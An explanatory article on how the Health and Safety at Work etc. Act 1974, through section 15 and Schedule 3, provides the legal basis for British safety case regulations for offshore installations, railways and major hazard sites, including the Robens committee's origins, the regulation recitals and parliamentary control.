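# How the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 became the legal base for safety case rules in Britain

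## The 1974 Act, regulations made under it, and safety cases

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the main statute on occupational health and safety in Great Britain. It places broad duties on employers and others, and lets ministers add detailed requirements through regulations. Ministers have used that power to make the operators of some of the country's most dangerous activities, including offshore oil and gas installations and railways, explain in writing how they control the risks. This document is usually called a safety case, or a safety report at chemical plants and other onshore major hazard sites.

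The 1974 Act does not mention safety cases. It became law on 31 July 1974, two months after the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and fourteen years before the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the two disasters most closely tied to safety case rules. Parliament had to widen the Act's purposes before it could support safety case rules for offshore installations and railways. It did so for the offshore industry in the Offshore Safety Act 1992, and for railways in one section of the Act that privatised the rail industry, the Railways Act 1993. The common claim that the safety case regimes came in "without new primary statutes" is therefore only partly right. Safety cases for nuclear sites rest on licences under a different statute, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

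### Acts, regulations and enabling powers

An Act of Parliament is primary legislation, which both Houses debate, can amend and must vote for. Regulations are secondary legislation, which a minister can make only where an Act has given the minister authority to do so. They bind people as an Act does. Lawyers call the provision that gives this authority an enabling power. The main one in the 1974 Act is section 15, which allows the Secretary of State to make "health and safety regulations". The 1974 Act is a framework Act, meaning that it sets out purposes, duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to regulations.

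Since 6 April 2026, companies that store carbon dioxide under the seabed or produce hydrogen offshore have had to prepare safety cases, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, explains in *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. HSE had argued during consultation that both technologies could do significant damage to people or the environment, and that the law should treat them as major hazards. The change required only one set of regulations and one order, according to HSE's *Public consultation response*, so Parliament did not have to pass a new Act.

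Parliament still had a say, though a smaller one. UK Parliament's record of the 2026 regulations lists them as "made negative", which means that a minister makes the regulations and they stand unless either House votes to annul them.

### What the Robens committee found and proposed

The design of the 1974 Act came from a committee of inquiry that Barbara Castle, then Secretary of State for Employment and Productivity, appointed in May 1970. Its chairman was Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who was running the National Coal Board. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), opened with the annual toll of about 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries at work. The death rate in factories had fallen to roughly a quarter of its level at the start of the century, but the committee could find no clear trend in the figures for the 1960s. It suspected that the traditional approach was becoming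 less effective.

That approach was to pass a statute for each danger as it came to notice. By 1972 there were nine groups of statutes, including those for factories, mines, farms, explosives and nuclear installations, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates administered and enforced them. Yet about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools, hospitals and airports.

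Detailed rules also went out of date. The committee found regulations of 1921 for a lead-making process that industry had since abandoned, and rules for chemical works that dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical plant. New regulations under the factories legislation took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. Rules contained in an Act could be even harder to change. There was wide agreement that the controls on explosives and petroleum ought to cover liquefied petroleum gas, ammonium nitrate and several other substances now in wide industrial use. But that meant revising two old Acts that overlapped with a third, for which another department was responsible. A working party of officials had been studying the problem since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusions.

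The committee also doubted that more rules of the old type would prevent many accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 resulted from a clear breach of regulations. Most of the others involved working habits, untidy sites and human error. This is decent evidence about falls and dropped tools, but weaker evidence about machinery or explosions. The Robens report itself recorded that accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after specific regulations were introduced in 1965.

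The committee proposed a single Act, "primarily enabling in character", which would contain only what was unlikely to need frequent amendment. The Act would state the basic duties of employers and employees, and confer a general power to make regulations about any matter affecting the safety and health of people at work, and about related risks to the public. Wherever practicable, the regulations would set objectives and leave the technical methods to codes of practice, which are easier to revise. There should be no regulation where a voluntary code would be enough. The committee admitted that Parliament would lose some direct control over the rules, but thought this unavoidable because Parliament had no time to debate and amend most of them anyway.

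Some lawyers objected that a statement of general duties would merely write down the existing common law. The committee replied that few lay people know the common law. Ashton (2022) recalls in *Why Robens?*, a history of the inquiry, that the Trades Union Congress at first opposed replacing specific legal requirements with a general duty of care. Others feared that a preference for voluntary codes would weaken control. The committee answered that if industry dealt with more of its own problems, officials could concentrate on the serious ones, "where strict official regulation is appropriate and necessary". A safety case regime fits both parts of that argument, since the operator works out its own precautions and the regulator examines them closely because the hazard is so large.

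Political support came more easily. On the day of publication, 19 July 1972, the Employment Secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the Commons that reform was urgent and that he meant to legislate. Hansard (1972) records a welcome from both sides of the House. One government backbencher hoped that a comprehensive law would end piecemeal safety Bills.

### The layers of the Act

The general duties in sections 2 to 9 are at the top. Section 2 requires every employer to look after the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 protects other people whom the business may put at risk, including a chemical plant's visitors and neighbours. Other sections place duties on those who control premises, those who make equipment and substances for use at work, and employees themselves.

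The main duties on employers apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains this phrase using a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The duty holder (the person or company that owes the duty) must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must act unless that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice is greater than the benefit. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would clearly be proportionate.

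According to Ashton, the general duties would not have got into the Act without this qualification, but the reformers won a small concession in return, which was that no similar condition applied to regulations. Ministers can write "so far as is reasonably practicable" into a regulation, and often do, but they can also impose a flat prohibition, such as the ban on running an offshore installation without an accepted safety case.

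Regulations form the second layer. Parliament expected a lot of them. Under section 1(2) of the 1974 Act, regulations and approved codes were to replace "progressively" the older safety statutes listed in Schedule 1. The work went slowly. In *Reflections on Robens*, by Myers, Ashton and colleagues (2022), former HSE officials recall a decision to start with the hazards that needed attention at the time and to remove old law along the way. From the mid-1980s, European directives set much of the timetable.

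Approved codes of practice rank below the regulations and give practical advice on how to comply. They have a special status under sections 16 and 17, so a court trying a safety offence can take an approved code as evidence of what the law required. Ordinary guidance is the lowest layer and creates no duties of its own. HSE publishes a lot of guidance, including a guide to the offshore safety case regulations for the companies that have to follow them.

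The Act also created two public bodies, although the Robens committee had wanted one. The Health and Safety Commission (HSC), whose members included nominees of employers, trade unions and local authorities, developed policy and proposed regulations to ministers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) employed the inspectors and enforced the law. According to Myers and colleagues, the two were separated because inspectors needed independence from the interests represented on the Commission, and because civil servants in a separate body could exercise far more discretion than a board of outsiders could have delegated to them. A 2008 order merged the two bodies as HSE, although Myers and colleagues date the merger to 2009. HSE now proposes and enforces regulations, and the Secretary of State makes them.

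### What a safety case is, and the three duties attached to it

A safety case is a document in which an operator sets out the hazards of an activity and shows that it has the risks under adequate control. The current rules for oil and gas platforms, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, illustrate what one contains. A company planning to produce gas from a new North Sea platform must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak that meets a spark. It must assess how likely that fire is and what it would do, and describe the detectors, shut-off valves and fire walls that will prevent or contain it. It must also show that its management can keep those defences in working order, properly controls contractors and submits to independent audit.

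Under safety case rules, a company must argue that its own platform is safe, whereas old-style factory rules required every employer to fence the same dangerous parts of a machine. Three separate duties give the company's argument legal force.

The first is a duty on the operator to send the safety case to the regulator at least six months before production starts, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. This duty makes the company do the analysis and show the result to inspectors, but on its own it would not stop a company with a poor safety case from starting work.

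A company may not operate a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which means giving formal notice that it is satisfied with the document. After acceptance, the company must review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years, and the regulator can order revisions. If the regulator finds the revisions unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the company must then shut the platform down.

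A company could win acceptance for an excellent safety case and then ignore it. Regulation 28 therefore requires the company to ensure that people on the platform follow the procedures in the safety case, so far as these may affect health and safety or the environment. Failure to do so is an offence. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the safety case. It also has a defence if the failure was due to someone else's breach of a related duty and the company had itself taken all reasonable precautions.

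These duties can be imposed separately, and ministers needed authority from Parliament for each. Many regulators can require a business to hand over information. Keeping a business closed until an official approves its plans is a larger step, and prosecuting it for departing from procedures it wrote itself is larger still. Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act lists the subjects that health and safety regulations may cover, from the import of dangerous articles to the management of animals, but it has no entry for safety cases. Even so, the recital of the 2015 offshore regulations, the opening words in which the minister names the powers he is using, cites both Schedule 3 and section 15. It also cites three other Acts, including the Offshore Safety Act 1992.

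## How section 15 and Schedule 3 authorise a safety case duty

The 1974 Act never mentions a safety case duty, but ministers can impose one because section 15 gives them a general power to make regulations that serve certain purposes. Schedule 3 lists examples of what those regulations can cover. A regulation must serve the purposes to be valid, even if it matches an example exactly, but it does not have to match any of them.

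### The purposes that limit the power

Section 1 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out the "general purposes" for which ministers may make regulations. In 1974 there were four of them:

- to secure the health, safety and welfare of people at work
- to protect other people from risks to their health or safety that arise from someone's work
- to control the keeping and use of explosive, highly flammable or otherwise dangerous substances, and to prevent people from acquiring, possessing or using them unlawfully
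- to control emissions of noxious or offensive substances into the air from certain kinds of premises

The purpose concerning emissions ended in England and Wales in December 1996 and in Scotland in February 2015, according to the amendment notes to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The notes also list the 1992 and 1993 Acts that extended Part I for offshore installations and railways. Ministers adjusted the purpose concerning dangerous substances by regulations in 1996 and 2002.

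Under section 1(3), the risks that arise from work include those from the way an organisation conducts its business, the plant and substances it uses, and the condition of its premises. This matters for safety cases because they deal with management as well as machinery. Section 1(3) covers the risk from an oil company's poor supervision of its contractors, just as it covers the risk from a faulty gas detector.

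The Court of Appeal considered the limits of these purposes in *Vibixa Ltd v Komori UK Ltd & Ors* (2006). Between 1999 and 2002, fires destroyed three printing presses but put nobody's health or safety at risk. The two companies that had used the presses blamed defective machinery and sued the suppliers for the damage and lost profits. Part of their claim depended on showing that some 1992 machinery regulations were health and safety regulations under section 15, because a breach of such regulations can give a right to damages. The court rejected that part of the claim because the minister had not used section 15 to make the regulations. It added that he could not have used section 15 to protect an employer's property or profits anyway, because the purposes in section 1 are about health, safety and welfare.

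The judges did not need this last point to decide the appeal, and neither HSC nor HSE had made submissions on it, so it carries less authority than the rest of the judgment. But it follows closely from the wording of section 15(2), which allows regulations on the subjects in Schedule 3 only "for any of the general purposes". The Schedule therefore cannot add a purpose that section 1 lacks.

Section 15 alone would therefore let a minister require an oil company to show that a fire is unlikely to kill its crew, but not that a fire is unlikely to cost its shareholders money. Whether it covers environmental damage is less clear. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* treat some environmental incidents as major accidents. Their recital cites both the 1974 Act and the minister's authority to make environmental rules under the European Communities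 Act 1972. It does not link particular regulations to particular powers, but the environmental duties probably depend on the 1972 Act.

### A general power with a list of examples

Section 15(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives the Secretary of State power to make regulations for any of the general purposes, apart from nuclear safety and some related purposes that have had separate legislation since 2014. Section 15(2) provides that, "without prejudice to the generality" of that power, regulations may deal with any of the subjects in Schedule 3. The quoted words make clear that the list is not exhaustive. Without them, a court might infer from the Schedule's 22 detailed paragraphs that Parliament meant ministers to regulate only the subjects listed.

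Schedule 3 has a similar rule for its own contents. Under paragraph 23(2), mentioning a narrow subject does not limit a wider one that includes it. For instance, although paragraph 12 covers precautions against fire, ministers can still deal with fire under paragraph 1 as part of regulating a dangerous process.

The omission of safety cases from Schedule 3 would therefore be a weak ground for challenging a safety case rule. The challenger would have to show that the rule did not serve the general purposes, or find some other legal fault. Schedule 3 is still useful because it removes doubt about unusually intrusive rules. Paragraph 19, for example, allows regulations to authorise searches of people for articles that could start a fire or cause an explosion, a power that a court might hesitate to find in general words about health and safety.

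### What the regulations may do

The rest of section 15 sets out legal tools that ministers can use in regulations on any of these subjects.

Section 15(3)(a) lets regulations repeal or modify the "existing statutory provisions", which are mainly the older safety laws listed in Schedule 1. Lawyers call a power to amend or repeal an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power. Section 15(3)(b) lets regulations exclude or modify the general duties in sections 2 to 9 for a particular class of case. Section 15(3)(c) lets them specify which authority enforces the law.

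Section 80 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* deals with laws outside this group. It allows regulations to repeal or modify provisions in any Act that Parliament passed before the 1974 Act or in the same session, and in instruments made under an Act before the 1974 Act became law. Regulations can change later provisions only if these apply, exclude or refer to the law that the 1974 Act enforces. In every case the change must appear "expedient" in consequence of, or in connection with, something done under Part I of the Act. A minister could therefore use section 80 to tidy up the law around a new set of safety rules, but not to repeal an unrelated old statute. Several later Acts, including the British Waterways Act 1983 and the Roads (Scotland) Act 1984, extended section 80 to more provisions.

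*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, which govern chemical plants and similar sites, are an example of how section 80 is used. They replaced earlier regulations and amended other secondary legislation. According to the recital, the Secretary of State considered these changes expedient under section 80(1).

The most important provision for safety cases is section 15(4)(a), which allows regulations to impose requirements "by reference to the approval of" HSE or any other body or person that the regulations specify. Ministers can therefore require a company to satisfy HSE that each oil platform is safe, instead of defining a safe platform in the regulations. Without section 15(4)(a), a company might have objected that Parliament gave the power to make rules to the minister, and that the minister could not delegate the real decision.

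Section 15(4)(b) allows regulations to refer to a document, such as a technical guide, so that the reference automatically covers later editions. The 2015 offshore regulations do this when they define a field development plan (a company's plan for producing oil or gas from a field) by reference to official guidance "as revised or reissued from time to time". The minister therefore does not have to amend the regulations when officials update the guidance.

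Section 15(5) allows regulations to contain exemptions or to name someone who may grant them later, with or without conditions and time limits. The second method suits safety cases better, because drafters cannot predict every unusual railway or drilling rig.

Section 15(6) lets regulations specify who is guilty of an offence when someone breaks a rule, and provide defences. Regulations can also keep a type of offence out of the higher courts or restrict the punishments for it, although they cannot reduce the maximum fine that a higher court may impose. Section 15(7) lets regulations treat an offence as committed in a specified place, so that a court or an enforcing authority there can deal with it.

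Section 15(8) allows regulations to apply to a single case, and the Act gives "particular premises" as an example. A minister could in theory write separate rules for one refinery. Safety case regulations produce much the same result with far less work for the minister, because the operators supply the detail.

Under section 15(9), regulations do not cover offshore installations outside Great Britain, even where the Act itself applies there, unless they expressly provide for it. The 2015 offshore regulations include such a provision.

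### Offences and penalties

Section 33(1)(c) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it an offence to contravene health and safety regulations, or to break a condition of a licence, approval or exemption given under them, so safety case regulations do not need to create their own offence. Section 33(1)(k) covers false statements, including those made to obtain an official document. If a company stated in its safety case that a fire pump worked, knowing that it was broken, it would therefore risk prosecution for the false statement as well as for the condition of the pump.

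Until January 2009, the default penalties were harsher for breaching licensing requirements than for breaching safety case rules. If someone carried on an activity without a legally required HSE licence, or broke the licence's terms, a court could impose up to two years in prison after a trial on indictment (in the Crown Court, in England and Wales). For most other breaches of regulations, the court could impose only a fine, with no upper limit. The default penalties therefore did not allow a court to imprison a company director when a train had run without an accepted safety case. An inspector could narrow this gap by serving a prohibition notice, because defying the notice could lead to prison. The Offshore Safety Act 1992 had also added a power over penalties to section 15(6), but ministers did not cite it when they remade the offshore safety case regulations in 2005.

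The *Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008* replaced these rules with a table of maximum penalties in Schedule 3A to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. A breach of health and safety regulations can now lead to up to two years in prison, a fine or both after a trial on indictment. The penalties no longer treat licences as a special case. Fines in the lower courts have risen too. *Health and safety enforcement penalties*, published by the Office of Rail and Road, the railway safety regulator, explains that the old £20,000 limit per offence for companies in magistrates' courts applies only to offences committed before 12 March 2015.

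### The subjects in Schedule 3

Schedule 3 to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* follows no stated order, but its paragraphs can be grouped by function.

| Function | Paragraphs | What regulations may cover |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling things and processes | 1, 2, 3, 13 | Plant, substances, operations, imports, transport and emissions |
| Controlling who may act | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Licences and consents, registration, qualified staff, limits on employment |
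| Working conditions and precautions | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 18 | Health arrangements, ventilation, washing facilities, protective clothing, fire, training, animals, evacuation |
| Information | 15, 16 | Notifications, written particulars, records |
| Fires, explosions and accidents | 19, 20 | Searches, and what people must or must not do after an accident |
| Rules made by others | 21, 22 | Employers' own safety rules, and byelaws |
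| Interpretation | 23 | How to read the rest of the list |

Paragraph 1 of Schedule 3 gives the widest power. Under paragraph 1(1)(c), regulations may regulate or prohibit "the carrying on of any process or the carrying out of any operation", which covers almost anything an industrial company does. Paragraph 1(2) allows regulations to impose requirements on plant at every stage of its life, from design and construction to repair and dismantling.

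Paragraph 8(1) covers arrangements for securing the health of "persons at work or other persons". Paragraph 9 covers anything that affects the conditions in which people work, including noise and the stability of the building. Paragraph 14 covers instruction, training and supervision. Paragraph 15(1) allows regulations to require people to notify specified persons of specified matters, and paragraph 16 allows requirements about keeping records, including plans and maps. Paragraph 20 allows regulations to require, restrict or forbid particular actions after an accident.

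Two provisions in Schedule 3 come closer to a safety case than any of these. Paragraph 15(2) lets regulations empower inspectors to demand written particulars of the measures a person proposes to take to comply with safety law. But the inspector has to ask for these, whereas an operator must produce a safety case without being asked. Where circumstances vary so much that each case needs special provision, paragraph 21 lets regulations require employers to make their own safety rules and allow someone else to order changes to them. The reasoning behind safety cases is similar, but paragraph 21 does not mention a ban on operating until a regulator is satisfied.

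Paragraph 4 of Schedule 3 allows regulations to prohibit an activity except under a licence, "or except with the consent or approval of a specified authority". The regulations can also provide for the grant, renewal, variation, transfer and revocation of licences.

### The 1994 railway regulations, clause by clause

Ministers combined these powers in *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, whose recital cites five parts of section 15 and five entries in Schedule 3. A footnote records that section 117 of the Railways Act 1993 had extended the general purposes of the 1974 Act. Two ministers signed the regulations on 3 February 1994, and they came into force on 28 February, shortly before the new private railway structure began operating.

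A recital lists powers without matching them to particular regulations. The Court of Appeal held in the printing press case that courts should assume, until someone shows otherwise, that a recital names every statutory power the regulations need to be valid. The wording of the regulations matters, not what the minister privately intended. The matching below is therefore based on that wording, and is more certain for some clauses than for others.

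Regulation 4 forbids anyone to operate a train unless they have prepared a safety case and the right person has accepted it. Regulations 3 and 5 impose similar bans on whoever controls the track and signals and on whoever runs a station. Running a train is an "operation" in the ordinary sense of the word, so paragraph 1(1)(c), on regulating or prohibiting operations, is the natural source for all three bans.

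The bans depend on acceptance. HSE accepts a safety case by notifying the company that it is satisfied with "the case for health and safety made out in it". The closest match in the recital is section 15(4)(a), which covers approval by a named body, although the term in the Act is "approval" rather than "acceptance". It also covers approval by any other person whom the regulations specify, which mattered because many train companies had to obtain acceptance from the company that controlled the track.

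Under a schedule to the regulations, a train company's safety case had to give the main findings of its risk assessment and show that its management system was adequate, that it could ensure its staff were competent, and that it had arrangements for investigating accidents and for independent audit. Station operators also had to explain how they would prevent overcrowding and evacuate the station in an emergency. The likely sources of power for these requirements in Schedule 3 to the Act are paragraph 8(1), on arrangements for securing health, and paragraph 9, on working conditions, but neither fits well. Paragraph 8(1) mentions health but not safety, and its examples are medical examinations and health surveys. Paragraph 9 concerns the conditions in which people work, which hardly covers a crowd of passengers on a platform. Paragraph 1(1)(c) covers both subjects better, since a rule about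 how to plan a train service is a way of regulating it.

Regulation 7(1) requires the company to follow the procedures in its accepted safety case. The recital cites no power that specifically covers this duty. Again, paragraph 1(1)(c) probably supports it, and if not, the general power in section 15(1) should. The same is true of regulation 6, which requires a thorough review at least every three years, and regulation 8, which requires other railway companies and contractors to co-operate with the operator.

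The clauses on paperwork are easier to match to paragraphs of Schedule 3. The controller of a railway line had to notify HSE immediately when it received another company's safety case, and send HSE a copy if it accepted the document. Paragraph 15(1), on notification, explicitly covers this. Each company had to keep its accepted safety case at an address in Great Britain while it was current, and keep audit reports and records of what it did in response for three years. These record-keeping requirements fall under paragraph 16.

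Two more provisions of the regulations almost certainly match powers in section 15, because the wording is so close. Section 15(6)(b) allows regulations to provide defences, and regulation 7(2) provides two, which are much the same as those in the 2015 offshore regulations. Section 15(5)(b) allows regulations to name someone who may grant exemptions. Regulation 11 lets HSE grant them if the exemption will not prejudice the health and safety of the people it is likely to affect, and lets the Defence Secretary grant them in the interests of national security.

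Companies already running trains on 28 February 1994 had two years to prepare a safety case and have it accepted. This grace period corresponds to section 82(3)(a), which allows transitional provisions and different rules for different cases. The recital also cites the European Communities Act 1972 because, according to the explanatory note, the regulations replaced parts of regulations made in 1992 to carry out a European directive.

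### Five recitals compared

The table compares the railway recital with four others. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* preceded the current offshore rules, and *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* preceded the 2015 rules for chemical plants. The last column shows whether each recital also contains general enabling words, such as "all other powers enabling him".

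| Regulations | Sections of the 1974 Act | Schedule 3 paragraphs | Other Acts | General enabling words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways 1994 | 15(1), (2), (4)(a), (5)(b), (6)(b); 82(3)(a) | 1(1)(c), 8(1), 9, 15(1), 16 | European Communities Act 1972 | Yes |
| Major hazards 1999 | 15(1), (2), (3), (4)(a), (5)(b); 43(2), (6); 82(3)(a) | 1(1), (2), 15(1), 16, 20 | European Communities Act 1972 | Yes |
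| Offshore 2005 | 15(1), (2), (3)(a), (4)(a), (5)(b), (6)(b); 82(3)(a) | 1(1)(c), (2), 8(1), 9, 14, 15(1), 16 | Offshore Safety Act 1992 | No |
| Major hazards 2015 | 15(1), (2), (3)(a), (3)(c), (4)(a), (5)(a), (6)(d), (8); 43(2), (3), (4), (6); 80(1); 82(3)(a) | 1(1), (2), 15, 16, 20 | European Communities Act 1972 | No |
| Offshore 2015 | 15(1), (2), (3)(a), (4), (5)(b), (6)(b), (c), (d); 82(3)(a) | 1(1)(c), (2), 8(1), 9, 14, 15(1), 16 | European Communities Act 1972; Petroleum Act 1987; Offshore Safety Act 1992 | No |

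All five recitals cite the general power to make regulations, the power to set requirements by reference to a body's approval, and the paragraphs on operations, notification and records. The railway and offshore sets also cite paragraphs 8(1) and 9. Only the major hazard sets cite paragraph 20, on what must happen after an accident, and section 43, which allows regulators to charge fees. Only the 2005 offshore regulations relied entirely on domestic Acts.

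The recitals do not always cite every relevant power. The 2005 offshore regulations refer to official guidance as "revised or reissued from time to time", which section 15(4)(b) allows, but their recital cites only section 15(4)(a). The 2015 offshore recital cites the whole of section 15(4). The drafters in 2005 may have overlooked the point or thought that the general grant was enough. A provision's absence from a recital is therefore weak evidence that the regulations do not do what the provision describes.

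### Why no recital cites the paragraph on licences and consents

None of the five recitals cites paragraph 4 of Schedule 3, which allows a ban on an activity "except with the consent or approval" of an authority. This is not very surprising for the major hazard regulations, because a safety report does not need formal acceptance as a safety case does. It is odd for the railway and offshore regulations, because what they do is close to what paragraph 4 describes.

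The regulators treat acceptance as a kind of permission. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* lists consent, a licence and acceptance of a safety case as three ways HSE can allow hazardous work to start or continue. Nuclear Engineering International reported that HSC followed a 2000 discussion document with a draft policy on "permissioning regimes", a term that covered safety cases, safety reports and licensing.

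One possible explanation is that acceptance differs from a licence in law. The regulator issues a licence, usually with conditions it has written, whereas an operator writes its own safety case and, once the case is accepted, is bound by the procedures it chose. Under the railway regulations, HSE declared itself satisfied with a written case but did not formally authorise any trains to run. This would explain why drafters avoided the part of paragraph 4 on licences. It explains less well why they avoided the words "consent or approval", which do not require a licence or conditions. In practice, the distinction made little difference to a train company, which could not run trains until someone had accepted its safety case.

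The old penalties are a weak explanation for the omission of paragraph 4. Until 2009, acting without a licence from HSE could lead to prison, and ministers may have wanted to keep safety cases away from that rule. But the rule applied only where the law required a "licence issued by the Executive", and citing paragraph 4 in a recital would not have turned an acceptance into a licence. The 2015 offshore regulations also still omit paragraph 4, six years after the difference in penalties disappeared.

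Drafters may also have copied earlier recitals. The two offshore sets cite identical parts of Schedule 3, and they match the railway list except for the addition of paragraphs 1(2) and 14. Copying may well explain why the omission of paragraph 4 lasted, but not how it began. The earlier *Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1988* also omit paragraph 4, but they were probably not a model for a system based on acceptance, because they do not cite the power to refer to a body's approval either.

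The general enabling words in the 1994 recital cannot explain the omission. According to the Court of Appeal, such words cover an unnamed power if the regulations would otherwise fail, if their contents make it clear that the minister must have used that power, or if European or human rights law requires that reading. The court refused to include a power merely because the minister could have used it, and it discouraged drafters from relying on general words when they could name the power. In any case, neither set of offshore regulations contains the phrase.

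The simplest explanation is that the drafters did not need paragraph 4. Paragraph 1(1)(c) allows regulations to prohibit an operation, and section 15(4)(a) allows them to make a requirement depend on a body's approval. Together these produce a ban that lasts until the regulator accepts the safety case. Paragraph 23(2) prevents anyone from arguing that paragraph 4, as the more specific provision, is the only route to such a ban. This explanation fits the railway and offshore recitals, which all cite both paragraph 1(1)(c) and section 15(4)(a). Its weakness is that the drafters cited other paragraphs, such as 9 and 16, even though the general grant could probably have supported the same rules.

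No source shows which explanation is right. The omission probably does not affect the validity of the regulations, because the power to make them comes from section 15(1) and (2), which every recital cites.

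## How the regulations are made and what control Parliament keeps

HSE, the regulator, drafts most proposals for regulations under section 15 and consults on them. The Secretary of State then decides whether to make them law. Parliament can reject the regulations but cannot change them.

### From proposal to law

Section 11(3) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires HSE to submit "such proposals as the Executive considers appropriate" for new regulations. HSE therefore decides what to propose and when. Under later Acts, the Office of Rail and Road makes proposals on railway safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes those on nuclear safety.

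HSE must consult before it submits a proposal. Section 50(3) names only one organisation, ONR. Otherwise, HSE consults whichever government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and any that the minister tells it to consult. Section 50 does not mention trade unions, employers or the public, but HSE usually consults much more widely than the law requires. Scottish Engineering's *Health and Safety Update*, for example, told employers about two public consultations, one on better protection from lead and one on how companies report incidents at work. HSC also consulted on the offshore safety case rules in 1992.

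If ONR comments on a proposal, section 50(4) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires HSE to send the minister those comments and any reply HSE gave. No similar rule covers anyone else's comments. A trade union that objects has to rely on HSE to report its views fairly, or write to the minister itself.

The minister can accept HSE's proposals as they stand, or change them after consulting HSE and ONR. The minister can also make regulations that HSE did not propose, after consulting HSE, ONR and "such other bodies as appear to the Secretary of State to be appropriate". HSE therefore has a right to give its opinion but no veto. It must obey the minister's directions, so a minister who wanted a particular rule could probably tell HSE to draft it. These rules about the minister's choices do not apply to railway safety regulations.

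The minister then signs the regulations and lays them before Parliament. Under section 82(3) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, either House can annul them. An MP or peer has to propose a motion to do so, normally within 40 days, and win a vote. If nobody does, the regulations stay in force without debate. They can take effect before the 40 days are over. Safety case regulations do not need advance approval. Both Houses have to approve a draft in advance only for regulations about the duties of self-employed people and for the first regulations on a railway safety levy. Separate rules apply to instruments that also contain nuclear regulations.

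### What the 2008 merger changed

The original section 50 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gave the minister the same choices, but the proposals came from HSC. A draft of *The Legislative Reform (Health and Safety Executive) Order 2008* rewrote the section so that the proposals came from HSE. The procedure hardly changed, except that proposals no longer had to go through HSC's employer, union and local authority members.

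Some of the old balance between employers and unions survives on HSE's board. According to *Health and safety regulation in the UK*, a handbook chapter, the board has up to 12 members, and employers' organisations and unions are consulted on the appointments.

Ministers carried out the merger by an order under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, an example of how they can change an Act without Parliament passing a new one.

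### The mines regulations of 1993

A dispute over coal mines tested nearly every part of this procedure. *The Management and Administration of Safety and Health at Mines Regulations 1993* replaced detailed rules from the 1950s with broader duties and codes of practice. Deputies were the underground officials who both supervised miners and inspected part of the mine for danger. The most controversial change allowed mines to give these two jobs to different people. Opponents feared that inspectors would have to defer to supervisors whose pay depended on output. The employment minister, Michael Forsyth, replied that a deputy could not supervise anyone while away inspecting.

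The regulations took years to prepare. In the Commons debate of October 1993 (Hansard, *Mines health and safety*), Forsyth said that HSE had begun to modernise mining law in 1983 and had published a discussion document in 1988. Two formal consultations and at least ten meetings with unions followed, and HSC considered the proposals six times. The recital shows that the Secretary of State then adopted the proposals without modification.

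Parliament had much less time to consider the regulations. MPs left for the summer on 27 July. The minister made the regulations the next day and laid them before Parliament on 6 August, and they took effect on 1 October, before MPs returned. Forsyth explained that a change in ministerial responsibilities had caused delay, and that his insistence on an assurance from HSC about safety had added to it. HSC had also wanted the rules in force by 1 October.

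MPs debated a motion to annul the regulations before the joint committee that checks the drafting and legality of statutory instruments had examined them. The committee's chairman, the Labour MP Bob Cryer, warned that its lawyer thought their drafting was defective. Richard Alexander, a Conservative member of the committee, also criticised the timing, but he believed the regulations would improve safety and voted with the government. The motion failed by 254 votes to 292.

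The debate also showed how little control the unions had through their seats on HSC. Frank Dobson, the Labour MP who proposed the motion, said that HSC's minutes recorded its union members' opposition to the regulations. Forsyth, the minister, answered that the union members had not pressed for a vote and that some had missed the final meeting. He also used HSC's mixed membership to defend the regulations they had opposed, telling critics to ask themselves who sat on it.

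### What the courts will enforce

In 1974 the National Union of Mineworkers feared that a future government would use the new powers to weaken mining law. Sir Harold Walker, who had helped take the Bill through the Commons as a junior minister, recalled in the 1993 debate that Parliament responded by adding a passage to section 1(2) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The passage describes the regulations replacing older safety laws as "designed to maintain or improve" those laws' standards. Ministers treated this as a legal requirement. In a written answer in Hansard's *Mine safety*, Patrick McLoughlin, then an employment minister, told an MP that section 1(2) "requires" replacement rules to maintain or improve standards.

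The deputies' union, the National Association of Colliery Overmen, Deputies and Shotfirers, asked the Divisional Court to rule that the 1993 regulations were invalid because they fell short of this standard. The court refused. It treated the passage in section 1(2) as a statement of policy, not as a condition that regulations had to meet. It read "designed" as referring to the aim of the regulations, not to a result that a judge could measure. Even if the word meant "suited", the test would be whether whoever made the regulations thought them suited. The court thought it very unlikely that Parliament had wanted judges to choose between two sets of safety rules, and it would not overturn the outcome of a long and properly conducted consultation.

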